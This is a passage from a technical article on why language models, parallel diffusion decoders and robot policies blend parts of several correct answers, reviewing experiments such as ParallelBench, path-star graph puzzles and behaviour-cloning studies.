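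Gareev and colleagues tested whether removing the distortion improves text. Sampling whole texts directly is not feasible because it requires a sum over all possible texts, so they used a standard workaround, independent Metropolis–Hastings. For each final text, they generated 500 drafts with the ordinary sampler, moving from the current draft to the next with a probability that corrects for the rescaling. They scored the final texts with MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a set of texts resembles human writing.

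The corrected samples scored worse in most settings. For the largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, top-k with $k = 100$ scored 0.38 with ordinary sampling and 0.06 with the correction. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 scored 0.51 without the correction and 0.11 with it. The corrected texts were shorter and more repetitive, and often contained stray symbols or disjointed phrases. Gareev and colleagues attribute part of this to the high probability that language models give to repetitive loops. Within a loop, the sampler discards very little probability, so step-by-step rescaling boosts the loop less than other texts, and the correction removes this disadvantage.

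Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, found a smaller practical difference. They studied models further trained on human preferences, and used sampling to trade a text's probability against its score from a model of those preferences. Ordinary step-by-step sampling came close enough to the corrected version for that purpose. Neither study counted blended answers, and a MAUVE score could fall for many other reasons. But the results weaken the idea that step-by-step rescaling is a major source of incoherent text, because removing it made the text less coherent.

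### The king, the woman and the output layer

A language model's last layer could in principle cause an error that looks more like the robot's average. The network summarises the text so far as a list of $D$ numbers, $h$, and each token $v$ has its own fixed list, $w_v$. The token's score is the dot product $w_v \cdot h$. The vocabulary is usually much larger than $D$, so the scores of different tokens can't all vary independently. Researchers call this limit the *softmax bottleneck*, after *softmax*, the formula that turns the scores into probabilities. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved that if $D$ is too small for the variety of distributions in a language, the model must get at least one of them wrong, whatever its parameters.

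Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks*, illustrate the problem with an example that Chang and McCallum published in 2022. A jester has to choose between the king and the woman, and the next word could be either. In many models the lists for four related words form a rough parallelogram, in which the step from "man" to "king" equals the step from "woman" to "queen". It follows that

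$$w_{\text{king}} + w_{\text{woman}} = w_{\text{queen}} + w_{\text{man}}$$

Taking the dot product with $h$ makes the sums of the scores equal, and the softmax formula then makes the products of the probabilities equal:

$$p(\text{king})\, p(\text{woman}) = p(\text{queen})\, p(\text{man})$$

If the parallelogram is exact and "king" and "woman" both have probability $p$, the probabilities of "queen" and "man" must multiply to $p^2$, so they add up to at least $2p$. The four probabilities can't total more than 1, so $p$ is at most one quarter. A model that treats the two correct words equally would therefore write "queen" or "man" at least half the time. Giving nearly all the probability to one correct word would avoid this, but the model would then rarely write the other.

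"Queen" matches "king" in rank and "woman" in sex, so the error resembles steering between two routes and hitting the obstacle. But it isn't a blended answer under the three-part test, because the token "queen" belongs to neither correct answer.

Chang and colleagues reduced the problem in GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by computing separate summaries for words already in the text and for the most likely candidates. Together with other changes to the last layer, this lowered perplexity on Wikipedia from 24.3 to 23.4 in the small version and from 20.1 to 19.7 in the medium one. Perplexity is the exponential of the average training penalty, so lower is better. They also found that the problem had not completely disappeared in the much larger GPT-3.5.

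Later work suggests that the limit matters less than the original theorem implied. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that even with $D = 2$, a model can give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision. Once the earlier tokens determine the strategy, often only one next token is right, so the bottleneck doesn't force the model to give probability to wrong ones. It can still distort the probabilities when several tokens are right, such as at the step where two strategies diverge.

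Izzo tested how much of the mismatch in real models comes from this limit. For about 84,000 pieces of text, Izzo fitted the best possible scores with no restriction except $D = 2{,}560$, the size used in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The fit was far better than that of any trained model, including the largest. The last layer could therefore have represented these distributions well, and most of the error must come from elsewhere. It is not yet known whether the result also holds for the hundreds of billions of predictions made during training.

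The trained models had trouble with real uncertainty. Among texts that occurred at least 10,000 times in the training data, the 12-billion-parameter model did worse the more varied the continuations were, with a rank correlation of 0.81. One example was the Java fragment `@Expose private String`, where a variable name should come next. Although it occurred 14,151 times, the model's distance from the true distribution was 0.79. The fit was better for longer texts. An error of this kind at the point where strategies diverge would change how often the model picks each one, but the model could still follow the one it picked consistently.

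*Lost in Backpropagation* argues that the narrow last layer also obstructs learning. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the mechanism, in which the error signal covers the whole vocabulary but has to pass through only $D$ numbers on its way back into the network. This could slow the learning of the right distribution even when the model can represent it.

### A first step that training fails to teach

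During likelihood training, the model predicts each token from the true text before it, which is called *teacher forcing*. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle in which teacher forcing stops a model from learning which answer to commit to and when. The puzzle uses a *path-star* graph, which has a start node with several separate arms, each a chain of nodes. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the start and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from start to goal.

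Only the first node after the start requires a choice. For every later node, teacher forcing supplies the true previous node, and the model can look up the one connection that leads onwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. Once the model has learned the lookup, the later nodes provide no further training signal about the goal. The model fails to learn the whole search from the only token left, the first node.

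They trained two transformers and a model with a different architecture, Mamba, on 200,000 graphs each. With path length 5, accuracy was close to that of picking an arm at random:

| Arms | Accuracy of random choice | Accuracy of the three models | Completed an arm after a given first node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48.5–49.8% | 97.6–99.8% |
| 5 | 20% | 19.1–20.2% | 99.5–100% |
| 10 | 10% | 8.1–10.3% | 95.9–99.8% |

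For the last column, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first node and checked whether the model followed that arm to its end. It nearly always did, even when the arm led away from the goal, so the errors are coherent wrong choices. A model that had mixed two arms would have started on one and jumped to another, perhaps to reach the goal. Each graph also has only one correct path, so the nodes of a wrong arm don't belong to any correct answer and the first condition for a blend fails.

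The same check gives a rough estimate of leakage. On graphs with two arms and paths of length 20, the models completed the given arm 98.3 to 100% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate below about 0.1% per step. These steps are unusually easy because the prompt contains the exact connection to copy, but the result still shows that an autoregressive model can stay on a bad path for many steps.

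Two changes to training supported the explanation. When the models learned to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, they scored at least 96% on every graph with up to ten arms. In *teacherless* training, dummy tokens replaced the true answer in the input, so the models had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large then scored 97.8 to 99.9% on four of six graph types and zero on the other two, while the smaller models failed on almost every type. A teacherless model also writes the path in parallel when tested, but this doesn't cause blends here because the graph determines every node, so the conditional total correlation is zero.

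Bachmann and Nagarajan expect the same failure in harder tasks, such as planning a plot twist, but did not test this. Frydenlund (2025) disputes the conjecture in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. Small changes made the puzzle learnable with ordinary teacher forcing: hiding some of the answer tokens during training, training on branching trees, or sometimes asking for a path to a node in the middle of an arm. Frydenlund argues that these changes split the search into smaller tasks that a model can learn separately. In another experiment, models had to list which first node belonged to which end node before answering. They could identify both groups of nodes but mostly failed to pair them, so the hard part seems to be tracing an arm rather than planning ahead. None of the methods worked reliably as graphs grew, and Frydenlund tested only graphs with five arms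 or fewer.

Other researchers have changed the training objective instead. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) trained GPT-2 Large to predict later tokens as well as the next one, and the model then solved several path-star graphs. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), only a model that learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear reached perfect accuracy on graphs with five arms of length 5. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports nearly 100% accuracy on all the graphs tested for a model that also learned to predict its own next internal state. The architecture can evidently express the solution, and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the original failure to optimisation under the next-token objective. The models in the original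 puzzle were small and trained specifically on it, so their scores don't indicate how current large models would do.

### When several answers are correct

The path-star puzzle can't produce true blends because it has only one right answer. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a task that can. In this task, *sibling discovery*, a hidden graph connects each parent to a set of children. The model sees examples of two children followed by their shared parent, and has to produce new examples. A blend would put a child of one parent next to a child of another. The researchers compare the task to wordplay such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", where the writer needs the punchline in mind before starting the question.

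The efficient way to write an example is to pick the parent first and then any two of its children, even though the parent comes last in the text. With $m$ parents and $n$ children each, the model has to learn roughly $mn$ connections to do this. Teacher forcing encourages a less efficient method, because the parent is easy to predict once both children are in the input, and the model learns little from that prediction about how to choose the children. It instead learns directly which child can follow which, and there are about $mn^2$ such pairs. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore expected next-token training to need more data, but not to fail completely as it does on the path-star graphs.

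The score was the share of outputs that were coherent, new and different from each other. Adding teacherless training to the usual objective for Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, raised the score nearly fivefold on sibling discovery and on a related task, finding triangles in a graph. The model still wrote one token at a time at test time. A small diffusion model also scored up to five times as high as a transformer of similar size trained on next-token prediction.

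The next-token models scored low mostly because they copied training examples. Outputs could also fail by being incoherent or by repeating another output, but copying was the most common failure in almost all settings. Copying is not blending, because a copied example is a correct answer. Some of the incoherent outputs may have been blends, but Nagarajan and colleagues did not report how many joined children of different parents.

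Another method, *seed-conditioning*, is meant to make the model settle on a plan before writing. Every training example starts with a string of random characters unrelated to its content, and at test time the model receives a new random string. Models trained this way produced varied and correct examples even with greedy decoding, which normally gives the same output every time. In several settings, they did better than with temperature sampling.

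Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that the seed may replace the hidden choice $z$. Without a seed, the model has to compute a weighted mix over all plans at every step, as in the formula for the prefix posterior, whereas a seed could let it fix one plan at the start and compute only that plan's tokens. The researchers present this as speculation and say they don't understand why arbitrary strings become useful. On the smaller model, part of the advantage of seed-conditioning depended on top-k sampling, which had restricted the variety available to the method it was compared with. Seed-conditioning requires special training, and nobody yet knows how well it works on realistic text.

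## Experiments: text generators that fill in many positions at once

Blending is easiest to measure in a text generator that fills in many positions at once. A researcher can change how many tokens it fills per step without changing the trained model, so any change in the answers comes from the decoding. The first experiments of this kind were in machine translation.

### Repeated words in translation

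Gu and colleagues gave the name *multimodality problem* to the failure that produces "Danke Dank", the mixture of two German translations of "Thank you". One of their remedies was to simplify the training data. They trained an ordinary autoregressive translator, the teacher, then trained the parallel model on the teacher's translations instead of human ones. The teacher translates "Thank you" the same way every time, so the parallel model has fewer modes to mix. However, the teacher's translations are worse than the human ones.

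Blends in translations are hard to count because a long sentence has more correct translations than anyone can list. In *Mask-Predict*, Ghazvininejad, Levy and colleagues (2019) used repeated words as a rough sign of blending. When two translations put the same word at neighbouring positions, a parallel model can write it twice. In one example, their model translated a German sentence about French troops as "combat completed completed on 20 November".

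Their decoder fills in the whole sentence at once, then blanks out the words it was least sure of and predicts them again in view of the rest. It repeats this for a fixed number of passes, with fewer blanks each time. The second pass changed the example to "combat troops was completed". Over the whole test set, most repetitions disappeared within three passes:

| Passes | Repeated words, English–German | BLEU | Repeated words, English–Romanian | BLEU |
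|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 18.1 | 9.3% | 27.3 |
| 2 | 5.4% | 22.9 | 2.8% | 31.1 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 25.0 | 1.3% | 32.2 |
| 4 | 1.1% | 25.9 | 0.9% | 32.5 |

BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. A comparable autoregressive model scored 27.7 on English–German.

Repeated words are an imperfect measure because they miss mixtures such as "Vielen schön". Later passes also correct ordinary mistakes, so fewer blends account for only part of the rise in BLEU. In a more informative experiment from the same paper, training on a teacher's translations instead of the original data raised the English–German score by 7.4 points with one pass but by only 2.4 with ten. This fits the blending explanation, since having fewer modes should help most when the model writes every word at once. Ghazvininejad and colleagues point out that the teacher may also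 have cleaned up noisy data, which could account for some of the gain.

An, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Non-Autoregressive Transformers with Contrastive Learning*, blamed likelihood training for blended translations, because it pushes a model to cover every translation in the data. They added an objective that ranks the model's own outputs by quality, so that the model can drop translations it is unable to fit. This raised a strong one-step translator from 26.6 to 27.4 BLEU on English–German. The translator was about ten times as fast as an autoregressive model that scored 27.9. A plain one-step translator scores only 11.8, so the strong one had closed most of the gap before the new objective was added, partly through learned links from each word to the next. The form of the output therefore seems to have mattered more than the new objective.

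### How ParallelBench separates blending from lack of skill

BLEU gives partial credit for overlap and doesn't show why a translation is wrong. Kang and colleagues built their benchmark, ParallelBench, around tasks that are easy for people and autoregressive models. In ten of its 17 tasks, the model receives a list of names, described as a waiting line at a customer service desk, and has to copy, sort, reverse, shuffle or edit it. Five tasks involve writing, and two are puzzles. Each task has about 100 examples. For the lists and puzzles, a program accepts any valid answer, so it is clear whether an output is correct.

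Several tasks form pairs that differ mainly in the number of correct answers:

| One correct answer | Several correct answers |
|---|---|
| *Replace Index*: replace the person at position 2 with Juan Torres | *Replace Random*: replace any one person with Juan Torres |
| *Sudoku*: complete a 4×4 grid that has a single solution | *Latin Square*: fill an empty 4×4 grid so that no symbol repeats in a row or column |

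There are similar pairs for inserting and removing a name.

Filling several tokens in one step can cause errors in two ways. The model has less finished text to use when it predicts each token, so it makes more ordinary mistakes. It may also blend correct answers by taking tokens from different ones. Ordinary mistakes can happen in both Replace Index and Replace Random, but only Replace Random has more than one correct answer to blend, so Replace Index works as its control. If accuracy falls at the same rate on both tasks, the model lacks skill or context, but if it falls only on Replace Random, the likely cause is blending.

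In Replace Random, a model that picks the most likely name for every position at once returns the original list. This is a blended answer, because each name belongs to some correct answer but no correct answer contains all of them. It may not look like a blend, because the model seems to have ignored the request.

The two puzzles are less closely matched. The Sudoku grids start with 12 of their 16 digits filled in, while a Latin square starts empty, so the tasks also differ in how much the model has to work out.

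### Accuracy as more tokens are filled per step

Kang and colleagues tested four open diffusion models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5, Dream and DiffuCoder), the commercial diffusion model Mercury and six autoregressive models. The most detailed results are for LLaDA 1.5 on lists of three to six names.

When LLaDA 1.5 filled one token per step, it was nearly perfect on Replace Random but scored below 50% on Replace Index, which requires counting positions. With more tokens per step, its score on Replace Random fell quickly below its score on Replace Index, which changed little. This drop occurred whichever rule chose the positions to fill. Shuffle scores fell fastest, from nearly perfect to zero, while scores on Copy, which has one correct answer, stayed nearly perfect. The pattern was similar but weaker on the puzzles, where LLaDA 1.5 did better on Latin Square than on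 Sudoku with one token per step but lost that advantage as the number of tokens rose.

Replace Index had less room to fall than the other tasks because it started lower. A further experiment removed this difference. The researchers trained LLaDA 1.5 on 20,000 examples of each task separately, after which it scored close to 100% on all the waiting-line tasks with one token per step. When the model filled in several tokens together, Replace Index stayed high, but Replace Random and Shuffle still fell. The extra training had fixed the model's ordinary mistakes without stopping it from blending correct answers.

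Another experiment tested whether the theory predicts the failure rate. The trained model was given the brackets, quotation marks and commas and had to fill in only the names. When it sampled the whole list in one step, accuracy on Replace Random approached the predicted 37% as lists grew. When it took the likeliest name at every position at once, accuracy was zero, also as predicted. When it took the likeliest name at two positions per step, accuracy was 50%, because it keeps the old names until two blanks remain. Exactly one of those must change, so each has an even chance of keeping its old name. Small random errors in the model's scores then decide each position separately, and the result is right half the time.

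The published failures include one clear blend. LLaDA 1.5 had to shuffle Jack Burns, Jessica Martin and Tyler Lopez, and returned Jessica Lopez, Jack Burns and Tyler Martin. Two valid orders account for every word:

| | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valid order | **Jessica** Martin | **Jack** Burns | **Tyler** Lopez |
| Another valid order | Tyler **Lopez** | Jack **Burns** | Jessica **Martin** |
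| The model's answer | Jessica Lopez | Jack Burns | Tyler Martin |

The writing tasks lost quality in the order one would expect if blending were the cause. When the model filled in one token per step, nearly all sentences passed an automatic grammar check. As the number of tokens per step rose, paraphrases lost the least quality, because the original sentence limits the choice of words. Sentences built around four related words did worse, and those built around four unrelated words did worst. One paraphrase contained "an disrespectful student", which could be a mixture of "an impolite" and "a disrespectful". This evidence is weaker than the list results because nobody can list all the correct sentences.

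Parallel decoding also loses accuracy for reasons other than blending. Even on short lists, accuracy on Reverse depended on which positions the model filled first, although a list has only one reverse order. On lists of 21 to 24 names, accuracy on Copy also dropped sharply as LLaDA 1.5 filled more tokens per step. A drop in accuracy on an ordinary benchmark therefore can't be attributed to blending without a control such as Replace Index.

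### Why no fixed threshold works

Many decoders fill every blank whose most likely token exceeds a confidence threshold, and fill a single blank if none does. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, the list has ten names and each name is one token. In Shuffle, every name starts with a 10% chance at each position, so the decoder fills one position per step and never repeats a name. In Replace Random, each old name has a 90% chance of staying in its position, so the decoder fills all ten positions at once and replaces none of the names. Raising the threshold to 0.9 fixes this for ten names but not for twenty, because each old name then has a 95% chance of staying.

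Starting with the positions where the model is most confident also helps on only some tasks. Kang and colleagues found that this worked better than a random order on Reverse and Replace Index, where the errors come from lack of skill, but worse on Replace Random and Shuffle.

The researchers estimated how much a better rule could gain by finding, for each example, the lowest threshold that gave the best result. These thresholds kept accuracy high at much greater speed than any fixed threshold. A real decoder can't choose them this way, because it would need to know in advance which answers will be correct. But the result shows that the models can fill many tokens at once on some examples without losing accuracy, and that current rules don't identify those examples.

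### A commercial diffusion model compared with autoregressive ones

Reversing a list seems harder than shuffling it, since only one order is right. On lists of 5 to 20 names, Kang and colleagues found that autoregressive models generally did better on Shuffle. Mercury did the opposite. It stayed nearly perfect on Reverse, while its accuracy on Shuffle dropped as lists grew. This is what blending predicts, but the scores on lists of 15 names are less tidy:

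| Model | Tokens per step | Reverse | Shuffle | Latin Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 1.5 | 2 | 99% | 18% | 35% |
| Dream 7B | 2 | 91% | 87% | 35% |
| Mercury | Unknown | 100% | 92% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 65% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1 | 75% | 97% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 100% | 96% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Mercury still solved 92% of the Shuffle examples at this length. Llama 3.1 8B also scored slightly lower on Shuffle than on Reverse, and it was worse than every diffusion model in the table on Latin Square. The provider controls how many tokens Mercury fills per step, so the researchers couldn't set it to fill one at a time. The comparison is therefore between different models, which makes it weaker evidence than the tests in which LLaDA 1.5 served as its own control.

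The researchers also tested Medusa, which adds extra prediction layers to an autoregressive model to propose several tokens at once. The model normally checks these proposals and keeps only the ones that fit. When they removed the check and forced the model to accept two tokens per step, quality fell on most tasks, including Copy. Blending can't explain the drop on Copy, so this test doesn't show how much blending Medusa's check prevents.

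### Filling weakly linked positions together

Most of the remedies published in 2026 leave the model unchanged and try to avoid filling strongly linked positions in the same step. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, estimate the links from *attention*, the weights that determine how much a transformer draws on each other position when it makes a prediction. At each step, their decoder does the following:

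1. It averages the attention between every two blanks in both directions and treats the two as linked if the result passes a threshold.
2. It ranks the blanks by the total strength of their links multiplied by the model's confidence.
3. It goes down the ranking and selects each blank that has no link to one already selected.
4. It fills all the selected blanks and runs the model again.

Once half the text is in place, the decoder becomes less strict about blanks with confidence above 0.9.

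Attention is only a stand-in for dependence, so the researchers checked it on artificial strings with known links. Each string had five random digits and four more that were sums of neighbouring digits. A linked pair had a higher attention score than an unlinked pair about 93% of the time. Real text may be harder, since nobody knows its true links.

The method saves the most time when parts of the answer are unrelated. In a test with five separate trivia questions per prompt, the decoder needed 66 steps instead of 256 and answered 52.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 52.6% when it generated one token per step. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, it produced 106 tokens per second instead of 20, and accuracy fell from 39.0% to 36.6%.

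Kim and colleagues also ran ParallelBench on LLaDA with 15-name lists. The comparison here is with Fast-dLLM, a decoder that uses a confidence threshold:

| Tasks | Fast-dLLM: score | Fast-dLLM: steps | DAPD: score | DAPD: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from given words | 78.2 | 27.3 | 88.2 | 19.1 |
| Paraphrases and summaries | 60.4 | 30.8 | 59.2 | 24.6 |
| Waiting line | 55.9 | 9.9 | 55.3 | 18.7 |
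| Puzzles | 29.6 | 22.6 | 27.3 | 18.8 |

DAPD was better and faster at building sentences. On the waiting line, it took nearly twice as many steps without raising the score. However, the waiting line average is a poor measure of blending because it covers all ten tasks. In the original tests with 15 names, LLaDA scored below 20% on four tasks with a single correct answer, and preventing blends can't help with those. Separate scores for Shuffle and Replace Random would be more useful.

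Choosing which positions to fill together also has limits. In Shuffle, every position is linked to every other because no name may appear twice. A decoder that accounted for all these links would fill in one name at a time and gain little speed.

*DOS* (Zhou, Hu and Huang, 2026) uses attention differently, scoring each blank by how much it attends to text already in place and filling the highest-scoring blanks first. With LLaDA, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 31.7% to 84.3%. But the decoder filled only one token per step in that test, so preventing blends between tokens can't explain the improvement. The low starting score probably has another cause. Kim and colleagues saw a similar collapse in older decoders that treat the whole text as a single block, and traced it mainly to the model ending its answer too early.

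*Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trains a small predictor to estimate how positions depend on each other, instead of reading this from attention. The decoder then fills the least dependent positions.

### Letting positions compete

Zoabi, Ringel and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-Field Parallel Decoding for Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, make blanks with similar predictions compete. Each blank $i$ starts with a score $c_i$, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of its two likeliest tokens. For each pair of blanks, $D_{ij}$ measures the overlap between their predictions, from 0 (no tokens in common) to 1 (the greatest overlap among the current blanks). The decoder then updates a number $q_i$ for each blank twice:

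$$q_i \leftarrow \sigma\Big(c_i - \sum_{j \ne i} D_{ij}\, q_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

It starts from $q_i = \sigma(c_i)$ and fills the blanks whose final $q_i$ reaches a threshold such as 0.85.

Suppose two blanks both favour the token "3" over the next candidate by 10 to 1, and no other blanks matter. Each blank starts with a value of 0.91, which would be high enough to fill it. If their predictions are identical, the first update lowers both values to 0.80 and the second raises them to 0.82. That is still too low to fill either blank, so the decoder avoids writing "3" twice.

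This mechanism prevents repetitions but misses other blends. If one blank could be "New" or "Los" and the next "York" or "Angeles", the two predictions have no tokens in common, so $D_{ij}$ is zero and neither blank lowers the other's score. With even odds, both blanks stay at 0.5, below the confidence threshold. That threshold, not the competition between blanks, prevents "New Angeles". Zoabi and colleagues acknowledge that overlap is a stand-in that doesn't recover the true joint distribution.

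Across three models and four benchmarks, their decoder was on average 5.1 times as fast as a baseline that fills the most certain positions first, usually with a small loss of accuracy. For LLaDA 1.5 on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.7% at five times the speed. A test with Dream on the same benchmark shows how little of this depends on the competition:

| Decoder | Accuracy | Tokens per second |
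|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.5% | 11 |
| New decoder without competition | 72.4% | 56 |
| New decoder with competition | 73.2% | 49 |

Competition made the decoder slower and recovered 0.8 of the 3.1 points lost. That gain is 11 of the 1,319 test problems, so it could be due to chance.

### Choosing nearby tokens jointly

*Locally Coherent Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Hersche, Menet and colleagues, 2026) addresses the independence between positions. Its system, CoDiLA, adds a small autoregressive model with 0.6 billion parameters to a diffusion model with 7 billion. The large model predicts a probability distribution for each position in a short block. CoDiLA turns each distribution into a *soft token*, the average of the lists of numbers that represent the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The small model takes the soft tokens as input and generates the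 block one token at a time, so each token depends on the earlier ones in the block.

The researchers measured how often a testing script found no usable code in answers to HumanEval problems:

| Tokens per step | Diffusion model alone | With CoDiLA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 4% |
| 4 | 38% | 13% |
| 8 | 70% | 16% |

An unusable answer isn't necessarily a blend, but two further results suggest that the improvement came from choosing tokens jointly. Writing eight tokens per step as one block was 8 percentage points more accurate than writing them as two separate blocks of four. Replacing the small model of 0.6 billion parameters with one of 1.7 or 4 billion gave no consistent improvement, so the gain doesn't seem to come from the small model's own programming skill.

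When CoDiLA could stop partway through a block if its confidence was low, it matched the accuracy of one-token decoding at more than twice the speed. In another test, a related diffusion model filled in missing lines in the middle of a program. It solved 62.5% of the problems with one token per step and 53.1% with two. With CoDiLA, it still solved 62.5% at 1.3 tokens per step, and 61.5% at 1.5 tokens per step.

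The small model still receives only the marginals, so it has to learn from its training which tokens belong together. This should be easy for "New York" and harder for an unusual convention in one program.

### Feedback, revision and new training data

*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) feeds soft tokens back into the diffusion model so that its predictions for one blank can influence those for another. In the paper's example, the answer must be either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars". Ordinary parallel decoding makes "Harry Wars" the most likely output, and feedback shifts probability to "Harry Potter". The model's inaccuracy contributes to the "Harry Wars" blend, because if its predictions were exact, "Harry" and "Potter" would have equal probabilities and the most likely pair would be a real title.

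Revision lets the decoder change tokens after writing them. Mask-Predict already did this, and with four passes it could translate more than three times as fast as an autoregressive model while losing about 2 BLEU points. Results on newer models are mixed. Kang and colleagues tried two methods that blank out doubtful tokens and predict them again, without retraining the model. Neither noticeably improved LLaDA 1.5 on the waiting line. WINO, a third method that can also take back tokens, did better than a fixed threshold across the benchmark but far worse than using the best threshold for each example.

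Asking LLaDA 1.5 to reason step by step before giving the list reduced the losses on Shuffle and Replace Random. In the prompt's worked example, the reasoning gives one order and the final list only copies it. But the outputs used eight times as many tokens, which cancels much of the gain in speed.

Training data can also prepare a model for parallel decoding. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (2026) trained Dream-7B on examples with several parallel lines of reasoning. With a decoder that forces parallel writing and a limit of 256 steps, the model scored 60.9% after this training and 31.0% without it. The original model did worse when forced to write in parallel than with its usual decoding.

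Some developers avoid the problem by giving up speed. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that the diffusion models closest in quality to autoregressive models mostly generate text in small blocks. At its most accurate setting, OpenPangu-7B-Diffusion uses blocks of four tokens and fills in one token per step.

It is unclear how the newest diffusion models would do on ParallelBench. Kim and colleagues' 2026 rerun used LLaDA, a model from 2025. Google's DiffusionGemma settles many more tokens at a time than the two per step in the 15-name tests, but it may also choose them better. Scores on Replace Index and Replace Random at several speeds would help answer this.

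### Why the results apply only to parallel decoders

The experiments on LLaDA 1.5 show that generating several tokens per step causes errors. The model solved Replace Random and Shuffle almost perfectly when it generated one token per step, but failed on the same prompts when it generated several, even after extra training on the tasks. Where theory gave an exact failure rate, the measured rate matched it. The effect varied by task, from no loss when copying a short list to complete failure when shuffling one.

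An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, so it doesn't choose tokens independently, which removes this cause of blending. Independent choices could return when several agents write parts of a program without seeing each other's work. Autoregressive models can still fail these tasks. Qwen2.5 3B solved 10% of the Shuffle examples with 15 names, but it also solved only 4% of the Reverse examples, which have one correct answer each, so its failures are more likely due to lack of skill than to blending.

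An autoregressive model could still blend answers if one strategy slightly influences another. ParallelBench can't detect this, because it scores lists only on whether the final list is valid. A test would have to identify which correct answer each part of the output came from.

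## Experiments: robot actions and images

*Behaviour cloning* trains a robot to copy demonstrations. Each training example pairs an observation, such as a camera image, with the action a person took at that moment. The trained network, called a *policy*, maps new observations to actions. A *regression policy* outputs a single action and usually learns by minimising squared error, so if people acted in two ways in the same situation, its best prediction is the average of their actions.

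An averaged action fails the three-part test for a blended answer because it belongs to neither correct answer. The two errors are related, since in both the model fails to settle on one mode. The robot error is easier to study because the experimenter can choose the modes and watch the robot hit the obstacle.

### Pushing an object past an obstacle

In *Manipulate by Seeing*, Wang, Dasari and colleagues (2023) had a robot arm push an object to a target with an obstacle in the way. Half of the 100 demonstrations went left around the obstacle and half went right. The regression policy pushed the object straight ahead into the obstacle in all 20 trials. The same kind of policy, trained on the same number of demonstrations, had succeeded in 70% of ordinary pushing trials, so a general lack of skill is unlikely to explain the failures.

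Two other methods did much better. One learns to score actions and succeeded in 90% of trials. The researchers' own method succeeded in 95%. It draws candidate actions from the demonstrations and carries out the one it predicts will end closest to the goal. It only takes actions that somebody demonstrated, so it never outputs an average.

### Changing plans halfway

An earlier remedy treats actions somewhat like tokens. In *Behavior Transformers*, Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022) sorted all demonstrated actions into clusters. Their network predicts a probability for each cluster and a small correction to each cluster's centre. To choose an action, the program draws one cluster according to these probabilities and adds the correction to its centre. The network learns each cluster's correction only from actions in that cluster, so it never averages a left turn and a right turn that fall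 in different clusters.

In one of their simulated tasks, Shafiullah and colleagues had policies push two blocks into two squares. The demonstrations varied in which block was pushed first and which square each block went into. The new policy completed the task in 71% of runs, while all six baselines scored zero. They observed that most baselines can reach one block but then either stray from the situations in the demonstrations or "keep switching between modes". They did not count how often each failure happened.

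Switching between plans produces a blended answer in the strict sense, because each movement fits some correct plan but the whole sequence fits none. It can happen even if a policy represents both modes perfectly. If the policy samples each action without regard to the past, an arm halfway between the two blocks may head for the red one and then for the green one. The Behavior Transformer reduces switching by taking several past observations as input. Many newer policies output a short series of actions at once, called an *action chunk*, which keeps the robot on one plan for at least that long.

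Two modes in the data don't always cause failure. In the same study, demonstrations in a driving simulator showed two ways around a building, and a policy trained with plain regression still reached the goal in 98% of runs.

### From random noise to an action

Most recent policies that can represent several modes are diffusion or flow models. To train a *flow* policy, the program mixes a demonstrated action $a$ with random noise $z$:

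$$I_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,z$$

The network receives the mixture, the observation and $t$, and learns to predict the direction $a - z$ by minimizing squared error. To act, the policy starts from pure noise at $t = 0$ and follows the predicted direction in small steps until $t = 1$.

Squared error still produces averages here, but the average changes during generation. In the obstacle example, with routes at −1 and +1, the prediction first points towards the average, 0, because the starting noise contains no information about the route. If the mixture has reached 0.3 at $t = 0.5$, the probability that it came from the right-hand route is 77%. The prediction now points right, which moves the next mixture further right. The half-finished action therefore helps determine the route, much as the text so far helps determine what comes next in an autoregressive model.

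When the steps add no further randomness, the procedure is a function from the starting noise to an action. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) prove a trade-off for this function. Let $L$ be the function's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two noise values, and let $\Delta$ be the distance between the modes. Noise values that lead to different modes must be at least $\Delta / L$ apart, and noise in the gap between them leads to actions between the modes.

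For the obstacle, $\Delta$ is 2. If the noise is a single number from a standard bell curve and both sides are equally likely, the smallest possible share of actions between the modes is:

| Largest stretch $L$ | Width of the gap | Actions between the modes |
|---|---|---|
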